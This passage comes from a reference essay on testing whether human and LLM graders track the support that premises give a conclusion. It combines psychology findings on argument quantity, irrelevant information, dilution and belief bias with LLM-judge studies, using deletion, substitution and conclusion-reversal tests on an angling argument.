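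The main experiment includes a more direct test, which uses the language models to judge whether the reasons were enough. Whenever a model had classified a text as non-toxic, Mothilal and colleagues deleted each of its reasons in turn and asked the model whether the remaining reasons needed another. For Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the answer was yes in only 1% to 9% of cases, depending on the collection of texts. For Ministral, a much smaller model, it was yes in 44% to 73%.

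Ministral almost never rated a list as sufficient, whether or not a reason was missing. It appeared far more sensitive to missing reasons because every answer that addressed the question rated the list as insufficient, while its remaining answers didn't address the question at all. But it rated complete lists as sufficient only three times in the whole experiment. Llama rated at least 89% of complete lists as sufficient, and it nearly always gave the same rating when a reason was missing.

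Not all of Llama's answers were mistakes. Mothilal and colleagues assume that every reason for calling a text harmless is necessary, because each one rules out a different kind of harm. But a model given the text can detect that it contains no threats, even if the list of reasons omits this. And if two reasons overlap, removing one doesn't weaken the argument.

Deleting overlapping premises together would avoid the second problem. Suppose the angling argument supported P1 with two further premises, that fish have pain receptors and that hooked fish show distress. Deleting either one could reasonably leave the score almost unchanged, since the other still supports P1. Deleting P1 and both of its supports should lower the score a lot. A grader that follows this pattern accounts for the overlap. One that counts reasons would take off three times as much for three deletions as for one.

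### Breaking a link by changing one word

Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, developed a way to find out which premises a model uses at each step of its own reasoning. The test problems are logic puzzles in nonsense words, so a model can't fill a gap from general knowledge. A typical puzzle says that all wumpuses are tumpuses, that all tumpuses are lumpuses and that Alex is a wumpus, and asks whether Alex is a lumpus. The audit has four steps:

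1. GPT-4o solves the puzzle and writes out its reasoning.
2. Nakamura replaces a word in a premise with a newly invented one, and GPT-4o solves the puzzle again.
3. As a control, GPT-4o also solves a version with a harmless rephrasing, such as "Every X is a Y" for "All X are Y".
4. A program compares the conclusions of each step. If a conclusion changes after the replacement but not after the rephrasing, the step depends on that premise.

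Across 50 puzzles, 79% of the dependencies the audit reported were real, and it found 82% of the real ones. Nakamura compared this with solving each puzzle five times and checking whether the answers agreed, but only 23% of the dependencies that method reported were real. Most of the audit's false alarms occurred because GPT-4o worded its steps differently from one run to the next, even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to minimise such variation.

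The results of swapping a word depend on where it is swapped. In what Nakamura calls *consistent* substitution, "wumpus" becomes "zqwumpus" throughout the puzzle, and it still follows that Alex is a tumpus. In *local* substitution, the word changes only in "Alex is a wumpus", and that conclusion no longer follows.

In 33 of the 50 puzzles, all of which GPT-4o solved correctly, consistent substitution left unchanged at least one step that depended on the edited premise. Nakamura's label for these cases, "right answer, wrong reasoning", is misleading because all 33 involve premises like "Alex is a wumpus", and a careful reasoner would also reach the same conclusion after a consistent renaming. Nakamura acknowledges this as a blind spot of the method. Local substitution helps find the missed dependencies, but breaking one link also changes every later step. Adding local substitution cut the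 share of correct reports to 60%, and a filter for these knock-on changes raised it to 76%.

A faulty edit can look like a discovery about a model, as one did in an earlier version of the audit. A programming error added the prefix "zq" several times to some words, so words that should have still matched after renaming did not. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out that the chain was broken, which seemed to be a peculiarity of the model. After Nakamura fixed the error, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the renamed chain.

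These audits examine reasoning that a model writes, but the same edits could test a grader. With an invented word such as "drell", consistent substitution turns P1 into "Hooked fish feel drell" and P2 into "Causing drell merely for amusement is wrong". Local substitution changes only P1, so P2 no longer applies to anything fish feel. Nobody can repair this gap from general knowledge, because nobody knows what drell is. A grader may mark both versions down for the strange word, but it should score the local version lower.

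The drawback of replacing "pain" with an invented word like "drell" is that the new word has no moral weight. If P2 has no exceptions, this doesn't matter, because P1, P2 and P3 prove the conclusion just as well with either word. If P2 has exceptions, a reader needs to know how bad drell is, and even a version that replaces the word consistently may deserve a lower score than the original. The test therefore suits arguments that apply a strict rule better than arguments that weigh considerations against each other.

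### More reasons or better reasons

Psychologists compared the effects of the number and strength of reasons long before anyone tested language models. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had people read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, describes the design. Some readers learned that the exam would start the following year, which gave them a reason to care, and others that it would start in ten years. The message contained many or few arguments, either strong or weak, which Petty and Cacioppo had chosen in a pilot study. Readers then rated the exam on nine-point scales such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

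Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that readers with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, regardless of the arguments' strength. The paper explains this by a rule of thumb that long messages are strong ones. For readers with more at stake, extra arguments were more persuasive if they were strong and less persuasive if they were weak.

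Cutting the message from nine arguments to three amounts to deleting six premises. The uninvolved readers would pass a deletion test, since the shorter message persuaded them less, but they would fail a test that replaced strong arguments with the same number of weak ones.

The involved readers are harder to judge. A weak reason still gives a conclusion a little support, so removing six weak reasons shouldn't make the case more convincing. But a reader might sensibly take nine poor arguments as a sign that no good ones exist, which is a fair guess about the exam. The nine-point scales measured readers' opinions of the exam, not how well they thought the stated premises supported the conclusion. Readers then listed their thoughts in a separate task.

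Other experiments make it doubtful that uninvolved readers always judge by the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two or six arguments. People who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after reading six, while the rest were unaffected by the number and responded to how likable the arguments' author was. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), uninvolved readers responded to the author's expertise. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment with three or nine arguments of moderate quality, in which neither involvement nor number had a significant main effect. Perhaps uninvolved readers use whichever cue is most obvious, which is only sometimes the number of arguments.

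It is also unclear what "strong" meant in this research. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo classified arguments by the thoughts the arguments produced in readers, without an independent standard of support. So the finding that involved readers preferred the strong arguments partly repeated the result of the pilot study.

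According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, the strong and weak arguments also differed in both how likely and how desirable the claimed effects were. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied these separately and found that more desirable effects made a text more persuasive. A moral premise can likewise be weakened in either way. "Hooked fish may feel pain" makes the harm less likely, while "hooked fish feel slight discomfort" makes it less serious. Both changes reduce support for the conclusion that angling is wrong, but a grader might detect only one of them, so they need separate tests.

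### What sways expert reviewers

Evidence about expert graders comes from Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024), in *STRICTA*. More than 40 biomedical researchers and students assessed 22 scientific papers by working through 45 connected steps, including yes-or-no questions about the results, the conclusions and the writing. Dycke and colleagues didn't alter the papers. They fitted a causal model to the answers and used it to simulate how the final verdict *Y* would change if a reviewer's answer *X* to one question changed from no (0) to yes (1):

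effect = E[*Y*(*X*=1)] − E[*Y*(*X*=0)]

An effect of 0.37 means that a yes raises the chance of a favourable verdict by 37 percentage points.

| Question | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Do the conclusions fully answer the research questions? | 0.37 |
| Are the conclusions relevant to the paper and its field? | 0.20 |
| Is the paper clear and concise? | 0.20 |
| Does the paper report its results adequately for its methods? | 0.00 |

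Dycke and colleagues see a bias towards well-written papers, regardless of their scientific content. That may be too harsh, since the verdict was about overall quality, which includes clarity. The top question isn't quite about support either, because a conclusion can answer a research question without being backed by much evidence.

The simulation also assumes that the causal model is right. Dycke and colleagues based its structure on interviews with two researchers and tried it out with three doctoral students. If reviewers who like a paper for other reasons also tend to call it clear, the model will show an effect of the writing that doesn't exist. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving some reviewers an intact paper and others a copy with weakened results or overstated findings, as Dycke and Gurevych did with automatic reviewers. A 1998 study by Baxt and colleagues, cited in *AI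 Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), used a fictitious manuscript to evaluate human peer reviewers.

### Comparing the edits

Swaps had the clearest effects on both the maths solutions and the toxicity explanations, but they aren't necessarily the best test. The replacement text in those experiments came from a different question or a different online text, so a grader could notice the change of subject without following any reasoning. Replacing P3 with "Bakers start work before dawn" has the same weakness. "Recreational anglers often start before dawn" stays on the subject but supports the conclusion no more than the sentence about bakers does.

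The next table shows how graders with different habits would react to five edits of the angling argument. The contradiction replaces P3 with "Recreational anglers hook fish to eat them", and the weakened P1 is "Hooked fish may feel pain".

| Grader's habit | Delete P3 | Off-topic swap for P3 | On-topic swap for P3 | Contradict P3 | Weaken P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts reasons | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
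| Rewards sentences about fishing | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Marks down words like "may" | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Supplies P3 if it is missing | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Tracks the stated support | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The on-topic swap is the only edit that lowers the last grader's score and no other grader's. A steady score after this swap doesn't necessarily mean the grader is at fault, because a charitable reader may assume P3 without being told. Contradicting P3 rules out that explanation, so if the score still stays up, the grader is ignoring what the premise says.

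Weakening a premise tests whether a grader's scores track degrees of support, but a score may also fall because of the hedging word itself. To check for this, an experimenter could add an irrelevant sentence to the argument, such as "Fishing licences are sold online", and then change "are" to "may be". A grader that lowers its score after this change penalises hedges even where they don't affect support.

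Going by the text alone, the angling argument has the most support with the original P1, less when P1 is weakened to "may feel pain", and the least when P1 is deleted. A grader that fills in the missing P1 could score the deleted version above the weakened one, because it could assume that fish certainly feel pain, whereas "may" shows that the author is unsure.

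## Do irrelevant reasons raise the score?

Adding "Fishing licences are sold online" to the angling argument as a fifth premise should leave the support score unchanged, whether or not P2 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong) has exceptions. If P2 has no exceptions, P1, P2 and P3 already guarantee the conclusion, and an extra premise can't strengthen or weaken that guarantee. If P2 has exceptions, an extra fact could matter by showing that angling is one of them, but how anglers buy licences doesn't show that. A score for overall quality may reasonably drop a little.

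A grader can mistakenly raise the score for any extra text, or for extra text that sounds learned. It can also make the opposite mistake, known as *dilution*, in which adding irrelevant or weak material lowers the score of a strong argument. These errors can cancel out, so a grader that adds half a mark for length and takes off half a mark for dilution will seem to ignore an irrelevant sentence.

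### An empty reason at the copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known evidence that an empty reason can persuade people. In a university library, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

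| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For small favours the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for big favours adding it made no difference. Langer and colleagues think that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, until the favour is big enough to get their attention. This fits the finding that readers with little at stake sometimes respond to the number of arguments rather than their strength.

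The evidence is thin, though. The difference between 60% and 93% is five people. Langer and colleagues compared the group that heard no reason with the other two groups together and found a significant difference (p < 0.05). Fisher's exact test comparing no reason with the empty reason alone gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the two experimenters also knew the study's hypothesis.

Few people seem to have checked the result. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the original paper, but its search for replications found only one paper, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). That paper reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, the kind of reason affected how many agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow a script and accept any reason.

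Agreeing to a request is also different from judging a reason. Someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may not have assessed the reason at all, or may have taken "I have to make copies" as a hint that the copies were urgent.

The same idea makes a good test for a grader. "Recreational angling is wrong because it is fishing for recreation" has the form of an argument, but the reason only spells out what recreational angling is. "Recreational angling, which is fishing for recreation, is wrong" has the same content and nearly the same length, but gives no reason. A grader that scores the version with "because" higher is rewarding the form of a reason rather than length.

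### Neuroscience that explains nothing

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote explanations of 18 psychological findings, some good and some circular, and added irrelevant but impressive-sounding neuroscience to half of the versions. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding.

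The added sentence attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge. This locates the process in the brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistake. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, such jargon merely translates what the description of the finding already contained.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Weisberg and colleagues of 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings, and they found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

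An explanation with an extra sentence is also longer, so the novices might have been rewarding length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Their 322 readers mistakenly rated explanations higher for being longer and, independently, for including neuroscience.

#### Does the effect replicate?

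Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate the persuasive power of neuroscience had failed. But they combined two claims, one about irrelevant text and one about brain images. The claim about images has found little support. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, report that brain images had almost no effect in experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They also point out that people sometimes cite Weisberg and colleagues as evidence about images, although that study didn't use any.

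The claim about text has held up better. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 people and found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own preregistered online study, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a surprisingly small difference given that the circular ones explained nothing.

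A classroom experiment by the same team had a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the irrelevant sentence barely raised students' satisfaction with the circular explanation and clearly lowered their satisfaction with the good one. That looks more like dilution than respect for expertise, although the irrelevance may simply have annoyed the students, which is a fair reason to be less satisfied.

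The classroom experiment used only one finding, and individual classes varied so much that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students. In the online study, ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations. An experimenter who adds one irrelevant sentence to one moral argument is therefore likely to learn more about that sentence than about the grader, so a sound test needs many arguments and many additions.

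#### Expertise in a moral argument

All these readers rated how satisfying an explanation was. Someone can like learning which part of the brain is involved without thinking that it makes a claim better supported, so the effect on support scores may be a different size.

In two experiments by Scurich and Shniderman, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the outcome matched their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Similarly, a grader biased against angling might give a higher score to an argument against angling when jargon is added, but not to an argument for it. Experimenters should therefore add the same material to arguments on both sides.

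A suitable addition to the angling argument would be "Brain scans show that anglers' enjoyment involves the brain's reward circuits." This restates the "amusement" in P3 (anglers hook fish merely for amusement) in neuroscientific terms and adds no support for the conclusion. The comparison is a plain, irrelevant sentence of the same length about fishing licences. If both sentences raise the score, the grader is rewarding length, but if only the brain-scan sentence does, it is rewarding apparent expertise.

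References can also make an argument sound expert, and fake ones do mislead LLM judges, according to the 2025 guidelines for software engineering studies. If a judge can't look up a reference, trusting it is more excusable when scoring overall quality than when scoring support. A reference for P1 (hooked fish feel pain) makes P1 easier to accept, but support is scored with P1 already taken as given, so even a genuine reference shouldn't raise the score.

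### When weak evidence drags down strong

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) coined the term "dilution". Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe an example from that 1981 work and a follow-up by Zukier. People made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only that he studied 3 hours a week, or only that he studied 31. Their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned irrelevant facts such as how many plants he kept.

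Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates, who predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. They told the undergraduates to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if nothing they read was useful. Some read only how long Robert studied. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another group read how long he studied and other facts relevant to his grades, for instance that he found his courses interesting. Half the undergraduates expected to explain their impressions in an interview afterwards.

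The table gives the average distance between the predictions and 3.0, so a larger number means a more confident prediction.

| What they read about Robert | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and further relevant facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts reduced confidence by almost half among people who expected no interview and by more than four fifths among those who expected one. Expecting an interview made people respond more to all the extra information, useful or not. In their notes, one decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability and so of poor grades, and another that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. Developers often have an LLM judge explain its score, hoping to make it more careful. These results are a reason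 to check whether explaining the score also leads the judge to treat every sentence as relevant.

The predictions for the hard-working and the idle Robert were nearly symmetrical. Irrelevant facts moved both towards the middle, lowering the first Robert's predicted grades and raising the second's. A grader that made the same error would lower its score for a strong argument and raise it for a weak one, whereas a grader that rewarded added material regardless of relevance would raise both scores. An experimenter can therefore tell the two errors apart by adding the same irrelevant sentence to strong and weak arguments and reporting the results separately.

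#### Adding and averaging

The usual explanation of dilution is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an early experiment by Shanteau. One box contains 70% white beads and 30% red, and another contains the reverse. An experimenter draws beads from one of the boxes, replacing each one before drawing the next, and people estimate the probability that the box is the mostly white one.

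Each white bead multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly white box by 0.7/0.3, and each red bead multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. If the two boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads give odds of (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or 84%. A white and a red bead together multiply the odds by 1, so drawing one of each should leave the odds unchanged.

| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability | Average estimate | Share of white beads |
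|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69.3% | 100% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64.0% | 75% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 60.6% | 67% |

The estimates fell with the share of white beads, as they would if people were averaging. This error is clearer than the one about Robert because the correct answer follows from arithmetic, without any judgment about whether tennis is relevant to grades.

Averaging also causes weak but *relevant* evidence to lower confidence in the conclusion it supports. Hotaling and colleagues adapt an example from McKenzie, Lee and Chen, in which a witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank. A second witness saw only that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. This second account should make Smith's guilt slightly more likely, since it rules out many other suspects, but hearing it usually makes people less sure that he is guilty.

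P4 (lost fishing line kills water birds) gives only weak support to the conclusion of the angling argument. With the earlier figures of 0.8 for the main case and 0.2 for P4, Yanal's method gave the whole argument 0.84, while averaging the two would give 0.5. Deleting P4 should lower the score slightly or not at all. A grader that averages would raise the score, which can't be right here because P4 doesn't count against the conclusion.

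Hotaling and colleagues' own experiment suggests that dilution depends on how people take in evidence. Nineteen students judged which of two families a blended face belonged to. The top and bottom halves could resemble that family to different degrees. Dilution was greater when the halves were set apart, so that the students had to combine them deliberately, than when they formed a normal face. Reading an argument premise by premise is more like judging the separated halves.

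#### Were the irrelevant facts irrelevant?

In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart dispute the explanation. They argue that Nisbett and colleagues' irrelevant facts made the person seem a less typical member of the group. Keeping plants, for example, may not fit people's picture of an idle student. In two experiments, they found that the effect depended on how typical the added facts were, and that some facts could remove or even reverse it. On this account, readers are revising their idea of what the person is like rather than averaging.

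*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers another explanation, that people normally mention things because they matter. A reader who learns that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume the writer had a reason to mention it. Similarly, a grader could reasonably treat the licence sentence as a hint that angling is legal and well regulated. But this can't fully explain the effect, which still appeared when Tetlock and Boettger told their undergraduates that the information might not be useful.

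Tetlock and Boettger also took more care than most to choose irrelevant facts, and their procedure would suit moral arguments:

1. They asked 45 students to rate each fact separately, and kept only facts that at least 80% considered useless for the prediction.
2. They asked 15 others whether the chosen facts became informative when read together.
3. They asked another 40 whether any fact suggested an *average* result, which would have justified a more moderate prediction.

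For the licence sentence, the third check would be whether it suggests that angling is only mildly wrong. None of the checks rules out Peters and Rothbart's explanation entirely, since a fact that people consider useless may still affect how they picture an angler. An instruction that some sentences may be irrelevant would at least remove the grounds for assuming that the author included each one for a reason.

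### Padding and automated scores

Older essay-scoring programs rewarded padding, a weakness students have an obvious motive to look for. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2002, Powers and colleagues showed that writers could inflate their scores from an early program by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs. Phrases such as "on the other hand" also had an outsized effect. In 2025, Ravindran and Choi found that a scorer built on a more modern neural network was still sensitive to repetition, changing its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale when an essay appeared twice in a row.

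Walsh and Ivan tested a newer system that scores short answers to questions about difficult situations at work or university, such as how two friends leading a group project could have planned it better. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models to detect particular features in an answer, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and a simple statistical formula to convert these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added four kinds of text to 545 answers and scored them again.

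| Text added | Average words | Average score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | 1.17 |
| The whole answer again | 107 | 2.82 | 1.12 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | 1.15 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 | 1.02 |

Length alone doesn't raise the score. Adding a summary of the situation made answers 77% longer but didn't change the average. There is also little sign that irrelevant text pulled scores towards the middle. That could have narrowed the spread without changing the average, but the spread hardly changed with either the summary or the sentence naming the skill.

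Repeating the answer lowered scores, whereas with the older programs it raised them. A penalty for unclear writing is a more likely cause than dilution, since averaging two identical answers gives the same result as one. Such a penalty may be fair in a score of communication skills, but it would be a mistake in a support score, because repetition doesn't weaken the link between reasons and conclusion.

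The stock sentence raised scores slightly. Walsh and Ivan accept that it has some relevant content, so part of the rise may be justified. In a moral argument, an equivalent sentence might be "We must weigh the interests of everyone affected", which sounds conscientious but doesn't show which conclusion those interests support.

The system also gave slightly higher scores to sophisticated wording. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels while keeping their meaning. The simplest versions averaged 2.89 and the most complex 3.22. They emphasise that moderate changes in reading level made little difference, but the 0.33-point gap between the extremes is larger than the effect of repeating the whole answer. The system may be mildly rewarding apparent expertise, or the simplest versions may have lost some detail, since they were about seven words shorter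 than the most complex.

Another experiment paired answers with the wrong questions. When the new question tested a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. When it tested the same skill, the score fell only to 2.38. An answer could keep about two thirds of its marks above the minimum by showing general signs of a skill such as collaboration, even if it didn't address the situation in the question. A grader of moral arguments might likewise reward familiar remarks about animal suffering whether or not they bear on the conclusion. Irrelevant additions that stay close to the topic are therefore a harder test than the licence sentence.

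Walsh and Ivan tested only one system, so their results don't show that language models in general are unaffected by padding. They also work for the company that runs the test the system scores. Their system checks for listed features, so repeated text adds nothing new, but an LLM judge that gives a single overall impression lacks that protection. The older programs also scored essays rather than short answers about conduct, so the type of model isn't the only difference.

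### Irrelevant evidence in graded amounts

Most of these experiments compare some irrelevant material with none, but *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) varied the amount. Its dataset contains arguments on 98 controversial topics from the debate website ProCon.org and about 6,500 of the web pages those arguments cite. The paper used this dataset to test LLMs as judges of systems that search for evidence and write an argument from it.

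They first replaced some of the documents such a system had found with random documents on other topics. A judge then estimated how relevant the documents were. One version gave the whole set a single score, and the other rated each document separately. The second column shows the share of documents that were relevant according to ProCon's citations.

| Documents replaced | Actually relevant | Single score | Document by document |
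|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The single score was almost useless, since it never fell below 0.8 and was higher when half of the documents were replaced than when a tenth were. The separate ratings followed the true figures closely. The judge could evidently identify an irrelevant document when it had to consider that document, but its overall score didn't reflect this.

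Dhole and colleagues then altered the arguments themselves, using GPT-4o to replace 5 or 20 sentences, out of an average of 32, with invented ones that contradicted the evidence. They combined these changes with different amounts of irrelevant evidence, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score the documents' relevance, how well the documents supported the argument, and the argument's quality. With such large steps between versions, scores for support and quality generally fell as the number of invented sentences rose. When the researchers added versions with 2 and 10 invented sentences, the models could no longer reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. Dhole and colleagues conclude that such models can estimate the relevance of documents but are unreliable judges of support and overall quality.

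Only part of this bears on irrelevant reasons. An invented sentence that contradicts the evidence is false, not irrelevant, and the random documents never became part of the argument. They also replaced relevant documents, so the judges lost good evidence as well as gaining bad evidence. But replacing documents leaves the argument's wording unchanged, so a score for its internal support should stay the same. GPT-4o's quality scores changed less than Gemini's. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well make finer distinctions.

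Rating the parts first also seemed to improve the judgement of the whole. When GPT-4o judged only the quality of arguments, its agreement with human annotators was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. This rose to 0.43 when the model first rated each document and how well the evidence backed the argument. An LLM judge could similarly mark each sentence of the angling argument as relevant or irrelevant to the conclusion before scoring support.

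An experimenter could then add one, three and six irrelevant sentences and compare the scores. A judge that ignores the sentences it has marked as irrelevant should give the same score each time. If it marks them correctly but its score still rises or falls, it can recognise irrelevant sentences but doesn't ignore them when scoring.

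## Does the score follow the conclusion instead of the reasons?

Suppose someone who detests angling gives the angling argument an 8. The score falls to 5 when P1 (hooked fish feel pain) is missing, and it stays at 8 when an experimenter adds the sentence about fishing licences. The argument may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and get two extra marks because the reader likes its conclusion. Deleting and adding premises can't show which is true, because the conclusion stays the same throughout and so does any bonus for it.

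Psychologists call this bonus *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion. Some reserve that term for beliefs about facts and use *myside bias* when the conclusion involves a person's values, but the tests are the same for both.

### Reversed conclusions and mirror-image arguments

*Conclusion reversal* keeps the premises and replaces the conclusion with its opposite. The support score should then fall to near the bottom of the scale. Niven and Kao used a similar idea when they negated claims, and BERT did no better than chance on the negated versions.

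*Mirror-image arguments* give each conclusion its own premises, with equal support on both sides:

- Against: Any pastime that hurts animals for fun is wrong. Recreational angling is a pastime that hurts animals for fun. So recreational angling is wrong.
- For: Any pastime that gives people peace is permissible. Recreational angling is a pastime that gives people peace. So recreational angling is permissible.

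Each argument applies a strict rule to one case, so the premises support the conclusion as strongly as possible in both, and the scores should match. The rule about peace is hard to believe, since arson might give somebody peace, but that makes the premise less acceptable without weakening the inference.

Each test misses something the other catches. The table shows how graders with different habits would score the four texts made by pairing each set of premises with each conclusion.

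| Grader's habit | Premises against, "wrong" | Premises against, "permissible" | Premises for, "permissible" | Premises for, "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks support | High | Low | High | Low |
| Rewards "wrong", ignores premises | High | Low | Low | High |
| Rewards "permissible", ignores premises | Low | High | High | Low |
| Scores the premises, ignores the conclusion | High | High | High | High |

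If an experimenter reverses only the conclusion of the case against angling and compares the first two columns, a grader who simply detests angling will pass. Comparing the first and third columns, where only the reasons differ, catches that grader but passes one who ignores the conclusion. Using all four texts catches both.

When reversing a conclusion, the experimenter also has to change any other place that states or implies it, such as a title like "The cruelty of angling" or a restatement halfway through. Even then, a charitable grader may assume the new conclusion is a mistake and score the argument the author seems to have meant. Telling the grader that the author intended the conclusion would remove the reason for that assumption.

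### When logic and belief conflict

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) set the pattern for most later research on belief bias. Students at Plymouth Polytechnic read *syllogisms*, arguments in which two premises relate three categories. They had to assume that everything they read was true and decide whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

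In one pair of premises, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is obviously true, but it does not follow, because the premises could still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Other problems arranged the same categories so that the valid conclusion was believable and the invalid one was not. The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of argument.

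| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The arguments in the top two rows are like mirror-image arguments, since they have the same logic and differ only in how believable their conclusions are. Acceptance should have been equal, but it was 24 to 46 points lower for unbelievable conclusions.

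The middle two rows resemble a conclusion reversal. In the cigarette example, both arguments have the same premises, but only one conclusion follows from them. In the first experiment, students accepted the valid argument 46% of the time and the invalid one 92% of the time. Logic still had an effect, because when conclusions were unbelievable, students accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones.

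Stronger instructions did not remove the bias. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated the instruction at the end. The gap between the top two rows was still 38 points. Developers often instruct an LLM judge to disregard an author's stance, as in the GPT-4o example at the start of this reference. The Plymouth results give them a reason to check that the instruction works.

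Some students thought aloud as they worked. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, those who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who mentioned the premises first. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the two groups accepted it 73% and 54% of the time. Starting from the premises may protect people from the bias, or better reasoners may simply start there. Either way, an experimenter could easily try showing a grader the premises and asking what follows before revealing the conclusion.

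### Poorer reasoning or a lower bar?

In the first Plymouth experiment, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable, but accepted valid ones 38 percentage points more often when it was unbelievable. This may mean that people reason worse about conclusions they already believe. Evans and colleagues considered the idea that people accept conclusions they agree with and examine the argument only for the others, but their recordings didn't fit it well. Belief swayed even the students who mentioned the premises, and it swayed them more when an invalid conclusion was believable than when a valid one was unbelievable.

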